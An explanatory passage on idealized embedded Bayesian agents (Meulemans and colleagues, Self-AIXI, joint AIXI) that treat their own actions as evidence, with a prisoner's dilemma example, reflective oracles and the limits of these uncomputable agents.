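For an agent outside the graph, the policy terms cancel from Bayes' rule because every candidate environment is paired with the same policy. When the agent is inside the graph, its policy differs between candidate universes, so its own action is evidence about which universe it is in.

For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with invented weights, an agent gives weight 0.4 to a universe in which both players cooperate, 0.4 to one in which both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two in which they differ. If it conditions on cooperating, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it conditions on defecting, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it cooperates. If it did not update on its action, it would give the other player's cooperation probability ½ either way. It would then defect, because it would expect 2 from defecting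 and 1 from cooperating.

Meulemans and colleagues say their agents act as if their choices decided which universe they live in. To avoid dividing by zero, an agent has to give every possible action a nonzero probability after every history. Including one completely random universe among the candidates is enough to ensure this.

An agent that predicts its own actions won't necessarily cooperate. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, predicts its own policy but keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about other players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that one way of defining Self-AIXI's values would make it "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". Meulemans and colleagues prove that their own agents also behave like ordinary outside agents if their initial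 beliefs about policy and environment are independent. They argue that these beliefs shouldn't be independent, because it takes a shorter program to describe a universe with two similar agents than one with two unrelated ones. A prior that favours short programs therefore links an agent's policy to its surroundings, though the link may not have the right strength in a particular game.

If the true universe, with the agent in it, is among the candidates, the agent's predictions of itself and of everyone else converge to the truth. This condition is hard to meet because adding an agent's policy to the candidates changes its beliefs, which can change its best policy to one that isn't among them. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, and also with a new device that can predict programs that use it.

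Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show what can go wrong without such a device. Their *joint AIXI* applies AIXI's preference for short programs to actions and observations together, but its own behaviour is outside the set of programs it considers. In an environment that repeats each action back to the agent, some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from ever reliably learning that the environment does this, while the original AIXI learns it whatever the actions are. However, no computer program can generate those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one.

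Meulemans and colleagues call do() artificial for an agent that is part of the universe, since nothing outside the universe intervenes. But their agents make a substitution of their own. To find the best policy, they replace the predicted actions with a trial policy π and keep the predicted observations, which come from the weighted mixture ρ of all the universes:

∏ₜ π(aₜ | h) · ρ(oₜ | h, aₜ)

This is the formula for an agent outside the graph, with ρ in place of μ. These agents still cut their own decision procedure out of the model when they choose. They differ from causal decision theorists because ρ already includes what each action reveals about the universe.

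They also have the same problem as the agent at the fork. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, some initial beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. For example, the agent may take any departure from its habits as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, so it never departs from them and never learns that it is wrong. Random exploration could correct such beliefs, but a single exploratory action could also disable the agent.

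The ideal agents are not computable, so no physical agent could carry out these calculations exactly, and the ideal agents don't meet the limit on what fits inside an agent. Their predictions of one another are consistent partly because they all consult the same oracle, whose answers are consistent with each other. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and do not know how much of the benefit would remain for agents that can only approximate the calculations and have no shared oracle.
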